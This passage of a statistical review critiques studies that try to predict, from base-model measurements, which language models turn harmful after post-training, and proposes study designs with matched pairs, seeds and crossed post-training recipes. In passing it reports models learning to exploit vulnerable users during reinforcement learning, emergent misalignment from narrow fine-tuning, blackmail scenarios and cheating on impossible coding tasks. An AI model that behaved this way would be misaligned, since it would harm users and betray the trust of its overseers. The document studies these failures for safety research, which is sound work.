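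The predictors included parameter count, along with capability scores and safety benchmarks from Ren and colleagues. The table gives Spearman's rho between each predictor and later harm. On both safety tests, a higher score means safer behavior.

| Measured before reinforcement learning | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.84 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Capability score | −0.63 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
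| Sycophancy test | 0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrimination test | −0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Larger models became less harmful in Therapy Talk but more harmful in the other two environments. The formula-based 95% intervals for parameter count are −0.97 to −0.39 in Therapy Talk and 0.32 to 0.96 in Action Advice. They do not overlap, so the reversal is unlikely to be sampling error, although the intervals treat related models as independent. Two researchers who each tested only one of these environments could have drawn opposite conclusions. Similarly, Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment may not extend to other kinds of post-training.

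The team changed Action Advice step by step to find what caused the reversal. Describing the assistant as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with size. The correlation approached the one in Therapy Talk only after they also stated the users' vulnerability and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. This experiment is better evidence that the environment matters than a comparison of the original environments, which differ in many ways at once.

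Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that most safety benchmarks fail to predict later harm, with sycophancy the only exception. Eleven models are too few to support the first claim, because a study of that size would detect a true rho of 0.5 only about a third of the time. The second claim does not match their results, since the discrimination test reached significance in two environments and the sycophancy test in only one. Of the 21 correlations between safety benchmarks and harm, only the −0.87 for sycophancy would remain significant after Holm's correction.

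Even that correlation could partly reflect capability. Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.668 between capability and the sycophancy test among chat models. If capability were the only link between sycophancy and later harm, the product rule would give correlations of roughly 0.42, −0.60 and −0.51 in the three environments. The observed values are 0.31, −0.87 and −0.57, so only Action Advice (−0.87) shows a clearly stronger correlation than capability would explain.

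The study does not report partial correlations. If the correlation of −0.668 between the two predictors also held among these 11 models, the sycophancy test's partial correlation with harm in Action Advice would be −0.83. If the predictors instead correlated at −0.85, the partial correlation would be −0.46, with an interval from −0.86 to 0.27. Readers could use the published scores to check which figure is closer to the actual correlation between the predictors. The sycophancy result is promising but does not yet establish that the test helps distinguish equally capable models.

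### What the reinforcement learning intervals cover

The study includes two robustness checks. The first is a bootstrap that randomly draws one of three training runs for each model. Its intervals show how the correlation might vary if the team retrained the same 11 models once each, but they do not include uncertainty from the choice of models. The second check is a leave-one-out range. The table compares both with the usual formula for 11 independent models.

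| Predictor and environment | Rho | Bootstrap over runs | Formula for 11 models | Leave-one-out range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.84 to −0.57 | −0.97 to −0.39 | −0.94 to −0.82 |
| Size, Action Advice | 0.81 | 0.31 to 0.90 | 0.32 to 0.96 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Size, Political QA | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.13 to 0.93 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Capability, Political QA | 0.76 | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.21 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.49 |
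| Sycophancy, Action Advice | −0.87 | −0.87 to −0.45 | −0.97 to −0.48 | −0.94 to −0.86 |
| Sycophancy, Political QA | −0.57 | −0.76 to −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.44 |

In two rows, the estimate is at the very end of its bootstrap interval, as in *RehearsalBench*, probably because a single run per model is noisier than an average of three. For size in Action Advice, noise between runs alone produces an interval almost as wide as the one from the formula, which suggests repeating the training would be worthwhile there.

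Eshuijs and colleagues treat the lower limits of 0.12 and 0.10 in Political QA as a warning that individual models have a large effect. They point to a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for the correlation with size and to the smallest Qwen model for the correlation with capability. Their caution is reasonable, but the numbers are inconsistent. Each pair of models remains in nine of the 11 leave-one-out calculations, so their average must be very close to the full correlation of about 0.72. That is impossible if all 11 values lie between 0.12 and 0.56, as reported.

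The same problem affects all three Political QA rows. For sycophancy, the full correlation is −0.57, but no leave-one-out value is below −0.03. The ranges and the main results probably come from different versions of the scores, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The limits of 0.12 and 0.10 therefore do not reliably measure any model's influence, but they are a reason to recheck the Political QA results.

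### Early behavior and later harm

The study also tests whether harmful tendencies are visible before reinforcement learning. Three Qwen models began Therapy Talk with no difference in harm between the two groups of users, but during training the 4-billion-parameter model eventually became more harmful than the two smaller ones. Models with identical starting scores can therefore have different outcomes, although a more sensitive test might have distinguished these models at the start.

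The researchers measured the gap in harm before training for all 11 models and found no significant correlation with size, capability or sycophancy. They conclude that a model's initial behavior does not reveal its susceptibility, but testing that claim would require comparing each model's initial gap with its gap after training.

A second early measurement has the same problem. Using the models' original weights, the team compared how improbable harmful and safe responses were under each model. The measure's correlations with model size were 0.10, 0.00 and 0.13 in the three environments. Because size predicted harm in different directions, the team concludes that the measure cannot predict harm. But in Therapy Talk, where size correlates with harm at −0.84, a metric uncorrelated with size could still correlate with harm at up to 0.54 in either direction. Such a metric would be especially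 useful because it would add information that parameter count does not provide.

The only direct evidence about base models comes from two models, Llama-2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B. Eshuijs and colleagues trained both in the Therapy Talk environment, and both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Their chat versions, which have the same number of parameters, showed little or no harmful exploitation. The researchers attribute this difference to earlier safety training rather than size. Two pairs in one environment are limited evidence, but they suggest that the same base model can produce very different outcomes depending on its post-training.

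### 1,414 questions from two starting models

Asking many questions can make evidence from very few models look extensive. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from pretrained models with answers from models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or risky financial advice. Another language model scored the answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100. The team then correlated each fine-tuned model's scores on individual questions with the pretrained model's scores on the same questions.

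| Question set | Questions | Fine-tuned models | Average *r* | Models significant at 1% | Smallest *r* significant at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original emergent-misalignment questions | 24 | 16 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 7 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.14 |
| General user questions | 1,414 | 5 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.07 |

The average correlation is almost the same in every row, but the share of significant results ranges from none to six in seven. Much of that difference comes from the number of questions, since with 1,414 questions even a correlation of 0.07 is significant. The correlation also varies widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On the general questions, two of the five correlations must have been below 0.07 in absolute value, so the other three must average about 0.5.

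All the fine-tuned models started from one of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, a general version and a coding version. A correlation across starting models would therefore have two data points, and any two points with different values lie exactly on a line.

Even if there were many starting models, correlations between questions would not show whether the metric ranks them. Pearson's *r* compares each question's score with the model's own average, so adding or subtracting the same number from every score leaves it unchanged. Two invented models answer the same three questions before and after fine-tuning, and higher scores are safer:

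| Model | Scores before | Average before | Scores after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 80, 70 | 80 | 60, 50, 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 85, 75, 65 | 75 | 80, 70, 60 | 70 |

The correlation across questions is 1 for both models, but the averages rank the models in the wrong order. Model 1 looks safer than Model 2 before fine-tuning but is much less safe afterward. A metric could also rank models perfectly but fail to predict which questions each model would answer badly.

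The topic of a question can also be a common cause of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning. Any model has more opportunity to produce a harmful answer to a question about weapons or self-harm than to a request for a recipe. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the fine-tuned models with a pretrained model from another family. If that model's scores predicted the fine-tuned models' results equally well, the correlation would reflect the questions more than anything the fine-tuned models inherited from their own pretraining.

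The same study used the internal activations each question produced before fine-tuning to predict that question's score afterward. In cross-validation, the predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variance between questions. This could help a developer who has already chosen a model find the questions most likely to cause trouble. However, the tests covered only three combinations of model, training data and question set, and they predicted scores on individual questions rather than the behavior of new models.

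Asking more questions makes comparisons between models or training runs more precise. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. Lower training loss was associated with more harmful answers, and the correlation between loss and harmlessness rose from 0.33 with 50 harmfulness questions to 0.57 with 100 and 0.75 with 320.

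## Study designs that learn more from few models

A dozen released base models are too few to separate the effects of size, architecture, data and laboratory. A team that trains its own models can change one thing, such as the descriptions of AI in the training text, and keep the rest the same, so the analysis needs no statistical adjustment for scale.

### Four models that differ in what they read about AI

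Tice and colleagues ran the clearest safety study of this kind. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a stage called midtraining. One model trained on ordinary text. For another, the team replaced the 9.3% of pretraining data that a blocklist flagged as related to AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose the misaligned option in one model's documents and the aligned option in the other's. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

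The team based the synthetic documents on the 2,671 test questions from articles. It wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions from a textbook, so those questions test whether the effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, with the "AI assistant" system prompt after post-training.

| Text about AI | Base, articles | Base, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
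|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

Adding aligned examples lowered the base model's misaligned rate on the article questions from 45% to 9%, with a similar drop on the textbook questions. Post-training narrowed the gap on the article questions from 36 points to 29.

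The model trained with misaligned examples was the worst of the four before post-training and the second best afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Timing seems to matter, because models trained on such documents only in midtraining or only in a final billion tokens were still the worst after post-training, with rates of 47% and 48%. But the rate for the model exposed throughout training had already fallen early in midtraining, while the proportion of misaligned documents in its data was unchanged. The team has no clear explanation for this drop.

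### What four models can show

Each of the four models was pretrained with only one seed, and the published error bars cover only variations of the prompt, so they don't show how much the results would change if pretraining were repeated. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found in *DataDecide* that the standard deviation between seeds could reach 2 percentage points of benchmark accuracy in 1-billion-parameter models. If misaligned rates varied by the same amount, two runs on identical data would differ by less than about 5.5 points 95% of the time. The 36-point effect of aligned examples is much larger than that, but the 6-point increase from misaligned examples is only slightly larger. Misaligned rates could well vary more than accuracy does.

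Models of the same size can still differ in capability. After post-training, the model trained with aligned examples averaged 45% on seven capability benchmarks, compared with 49% for the model trained with ordinary text. This difference is unlikely to explain the first model's low rate of misaligned answers, because a model that understood the questions less well would have a rate closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

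The study is therefore good evidence that training text affects behavior after post-training, but much weaker evidence that the base model's misaligned rate is a valid metric. Across the four models, the rates before and after post-training have a rank correlation of only 0.4, and four models are too few for a significant result in any case.

Tice and colleagues also trained variants that received the synthetic documents at different stages, bringing the total to eleven data mixes. Rho is 0.79 across all eleven, but −0.14 among the six mixes with aligned examples, with an interval from −0.86 to 0.76. The metric separates models trained on aligned examples from models that were not, but a developer would already know which are which. The eleven are also not independent, since several branch from the same pretrained model.

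### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents in a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of one pretrained model. They trained the first on 230,000 of the aligned documents, the second on 230,000 of the misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

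The three versions ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, but with smaller differences than in the original study. That order mostly disappeared on conversations and agent tasks. The aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on all but two of the chat evaluations. The aligned version did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, while the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three versions' average scores on the agent tasks, which included opportunities to cheat on impossible coding problems, did not differ significantly.

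A multiple-choice metric could therefore predict multiple-choice behavior after post-training but be a poor predictor of how the model acts as an agent. The study does not show that scale weakened the effect, because the amount of synthetic text, its timing and the post-training also differed from the earlier study. Tice and colleagues had not tested their smaller models on agent tasks, so the effect might have been limited to multiple-choice questions in those models too.

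The version without the extra training was also trained on 340 million fewer tokens than the others. Comparing the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents avoids this difference because both were trained on the same number of tokens.

### What stays fixed can determine the answer

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) matched their models more closely. They inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the training documents, either throughout pretraining or only near the end. Both versions learned from the same tokens, so only the timing differed. To train a comparison model that didn't learn from harmful documents, they kept those documents in the batches but excluded them from the training loss, so the rest of each batch stayed identical.

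In one study of 3-billion-parameter models, early reflections led to safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, while late ones did not. Tice and colleagues had found that aligned examples worked almost as well when added only in the final billion tokens; the misaligned rate after post-training was 14%, compared with 12%. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied only when a set of safety measures started and found that the best time depended on how the finished model generated text.

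These results need not conflict, because the studies used different documents, post-training and tests. Varying one factor while holding the others fixed removes confounding by the others, but it can't show whether the effect would be the same if they changed.

### Six matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two base models that differ in one planned way. The researcher uses the metric to predict which of the two will behave worse after post-training, then checks the prediction. A useless metric has a 50% chance of being right on each pair. With six pairs, the probability that its predictions are all right or all wrong is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. Six is the smallest number of pairs that can reach the 5% level in a two-sided test, since five give 0.063 at best.

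Each of the six pairs should test a different change to the training data. If a team adds the same aligned documents to one model's training data in every pair, it will get good evidence about those documents, but the metric may only be detecting their presence. Changing the source of the web text in one pair, the filtering in another and the stories about AI in a third tests the metric more broadly.

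Such a test has little room for error. A metric that is right on 90% of pairs would get all six right in only 53% of studies, and one that is right on 80% would do so in 26%. With twelve pairs, a metric could make two mistakes and still pass, which would raise these pass rates to 89% and 56%.

Tice and colleagues estimate that each 6.9-billion-parameter model cost about $35,000, including post-training, so six pairs would cost about $420,000. Branching from one pretrained model is much cheaper. Their midtraining stage used a tenth as many tokens as pretraining, so twelve midtraining branches would cost about as much as one full run. But all twelve would come from the same pretrained model, and the results might not hold for branches from a different one.

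### Small models with many seeds

Small models let researchers study many more data mixtures. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 mixtures at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. To save compute, they stopped the second and third runs early at every size except the largest. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 hours, roughly what it would take to train 41 models like those of Tice and colleagues.

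One study ranked data mixtures using small models to predict which of two mixtures would give better benchmark results at 1 billion parameters. Rankings at 150 million parameters were correct about 80% of the time, although each model of that size took only about 2% as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter model. Fitting trends across several sizes did no better. A ranking at one small size is wrong whenever the better mixture at that size falls behind at the larger one, and the trends in the study often crossed.

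The small models' predictions were most reliable on tests where scores differed widely between mixtures and little between seeds. Predictions often improved when the score used the probability that the model gave to the correct answer instead of the share of correct answers, because that probability can change before the chosen answer does. A safety questionnaire for small base models could similarly use the probability of the misaligned option.

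van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied seeds more closely, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in training loss and ended up much worse. Scores on gender-bias tests varied considerably between seeds. The team suspects that the tests are unreliable and that the models' actual biases differ less. Splitting each test into halves would help to check this, since real differences between seeds should appear in both halves.

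The team also tried to predict final accuracy from statistics of the weights during training. They sorted checkpoints into five states and counted how often each run was in each. In the largest models, these counts explained 99% of the variance in accuracy, but there were only ten runs, and two failed runs accounted for most of the differences. Even if accuracy were unrelated to the counts, a regression using five counts with a fixed total would explain 44% of the variance across ten runs on average. At the four smaller sizes, the counts explained between 3% and 75%, and none of these results is statistically significant. The method seems able to recognize a failed run, but there is little evidence that it can rank ordinary ones.

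Each additional training seed gives a study of a metric another base model whose behavior the metric should predict, whereas a study of data treats variation between seeds as noise. Models trained on the same data are not independent, however. If the intraclass correlation between two seeds is 0.8 on both metric and outcome, twelve models from six mixtures with two seeds each provide as much information as about seven independent models.

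Tests on small models can also miss effects that appear in larger ones. When Minder and colleagues went from a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion, the advantage of early over late reflections on one set of dilemmas grew from about 4 points to 19. A team that tested only the smaller model might have concluded that timing hardly mattered. This comparison covers only two scales, which differ in both parameters and data, so it does not show what would happen at frontier scale.

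### Many checkpoints from one run

Each run in *PolyPythias* has 154 saved checkpoints, which makes it tempting to treat them as 154 models. Neighboring checkpoints are nearly identical, though. If the correlation between neighbors is φ on both metric and outcome, and fades steadily with distance, the effective number is

n(1 − φ²) / (1 + φ²)

With φ at 0.95, 154 checkpoints provide about as much information as eight independent observations, all from the same training run. Even eight is an overestimate, because training compute rises from each checkpoint to the next. Any metric and outcome that change steadily during training will correlate, just as they might across models of different sizes.

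Checkpoints are better suited to showing when a metric settles during training than to validating it. Averaging over the last few can also reduce noise, as Magnusson and colleagues did when fitting their trends. Validation would require post-training every checkpoint, and the researcher would still have only one pretraining run.

### Crossing base models with post-training recipes

All of these designs use one post-training recipe, and the order of the base models may depend on it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that this dependence can be strong. They gave base models documents about dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, a model of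 about 110 billion parameters that had been given the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

When the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two fine-tuned models still showed about equal knowledge and endorsement of the charter, so a questionnaire about values would not have revealed the difference. In another model, exposure to text about the charter increased charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

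A crossed design measures this dependence by putting every base model through every recipe, with at least two post-training seeds for each combination. The outcome for base model i, recipe j and seed k is then

outcome = overall average + base_i + recipe_j + interaction_ij + noise_ijk

The interaction is the part of a base model's result that is specific to one recipe. Without repeated seeds, it is indistinguishable from noise. The recipe term is the same for every base model, so it does not affect their order. If the outcome is an average over R recipes with S seeds each, its variance between base models is

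V_base + V_interaction/R + V_noise/(RS)

A metric measured before post-training can capture at most the base term, so its correlation with the outcome can be no higher than the square root of V_base's share of the outcome's total variance. If the base term contributes half of the variance in a single run, and the interaction and noise contribute a quarter each, the highest possible correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71.

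| Post-training of each base model | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| One recipe, one seed | 0.71 |
| One recipe, three seeds | 0.77 |
| Three recipes, one seed each | 0.87 |
| Three recipes, two seeds each | 0.89 |

If a metric is meant to work for recipes in general, it is better to use three post-training runs to test three different recipes than to repeat one. A developer committed to one recipe should repeat it, because the interaction between the base model and that recipe is then part of what the metric needs to predict.

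### Predicting a family left out of the analysis

Researchers can also learn more from existing models with a good analysis, if they fix one metric, one outcome and one main test in advance.

A useful test is to predict the outcomes of a model family left out of the fit. In the twelve-model example, this means fitting a straight line to nine models from three families, predicting the outcomes of the three models in the fourth, and repeating this for each family. The same procedure with training compute in place of the metric gives a scale-only baseline. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the held-out models, with ranks treated as scores.

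| Information used for prediction | Typical error, in ranks |
|---|---|
| Average outcome of the other families | 3.5 |
| Metric | 2.6 |
| Compute | 2.1 |
| Metric and compute | 2.4 |

The metric gives better predictions than the average, so without the scale-only baseline it would probably have looked successful. But compute alone predicts better than the metric in all four families, and adding the metric to compute makes the predictions worse. Four families are too few to rule out that the metric is useful, but these results give developers no reason to measure it.

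Zeng and colleagues tested their classifier by splitting models at random. This is an easier test, because the models most closely related to a test model can still be in the training set.

Hierarchical Bayesian models are another option for small samples. They resemble mixed-effects models but combine the data with a *prior*, a stated assumption about which values are plausible. In the twelve-model example, a prior on the differences between families could keep their estimated variance from falling to zero.

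The drawback is that the prior affects the answer. If the observed rho is 0.7 across twelve independent models, a prior centered on zero with 95% of its probability between −0.75 and 0.75 gives an estimate of 0.51, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.82. A weaker prior, with 95% of its probability between −0.96 and 0.96, gives 0.64, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.89. Researchers should state the prior before they see the outcomes and report the results under at least one alternative.

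### A plan for twelve pretraining runs

Suppose a team has the budget for twelve training runs like those of Tice and colleagues and wants to know whether its metric can rank models of the same size. It should train all twelve models with the same parameter count, architecture and number of tokens, but give each a different data mixture. The mixtures should resemble ones a developer might choose between, because a single extreme mixture, such as one full of text about misaligned AIs, could produce a high correlation by itself.

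The study starts with a pilot on smaller models. By the usual compute estimate, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1/38 of the compute of one full-size run. Four mixtures with three seeds each would take about a third of the compute of a full-size run. The pilot would give a rough estimate of seed variation and show whether the metric differs enough between mixtures to be worth testing.

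The team then writes down its metric, outcome and test, and simulates the study. It generates thousands of artificial data sets using the variation seen in the pilot and an assumed true correlation, runs the planned test on each, and counts the significant results. If too few are significant, the team can still change the design.

Each full-size model then goes through three post-training recipes with two seeds each, for 72 post-training runs in total. In the study by Tice and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning used less than 1% as many tokens as training the base model. Even with preference optimization, all 72 runs together would probably take about as much compute as one more pretraining run.

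With the variances assumed in the crossed design, a metric that correlates at 0.8 with the base term would have an expected correlation of 0.72 with the averaged outcome, and the study would have about a 73% chance of a significant result. With a single post-training run per model, the expected correlation would fall to 0.57 and the chance of a significant result to 47%.

The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation if the metric's true correlation with the averaged outcome were about 0.76. A metric that strong would identify the worse of two models about 78% of the time. Even if the study found a correlation of exactly 0.76, the 95% interval would run from 0.25 to 0.94. A metric that identified the worse model in two-thirds of pairs could help a developer, but this study would probably fail to detect its correlation with the outcome.

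All twelve models have the same scale, so a scale-only baseline would do no better than guessing. The team should still check whether general benchmark scores predict the outcome as well as the metric does, because training data can change capability at a fixed size. The team should also publish predictions for a few base models from another laboratory before post-training them. A few models can't validate the metric outside the original laboratory, but clear failures would be a warning against using it there.

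If the team mainly wants to know whether one change to the data makes models safer, it should split the twelve runs into six pairs and make that change in one run of each pair. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 percentage points and the effect is similar in every pair, a paired *t*-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the difference would have to be about 10 points for the same chance of detection.
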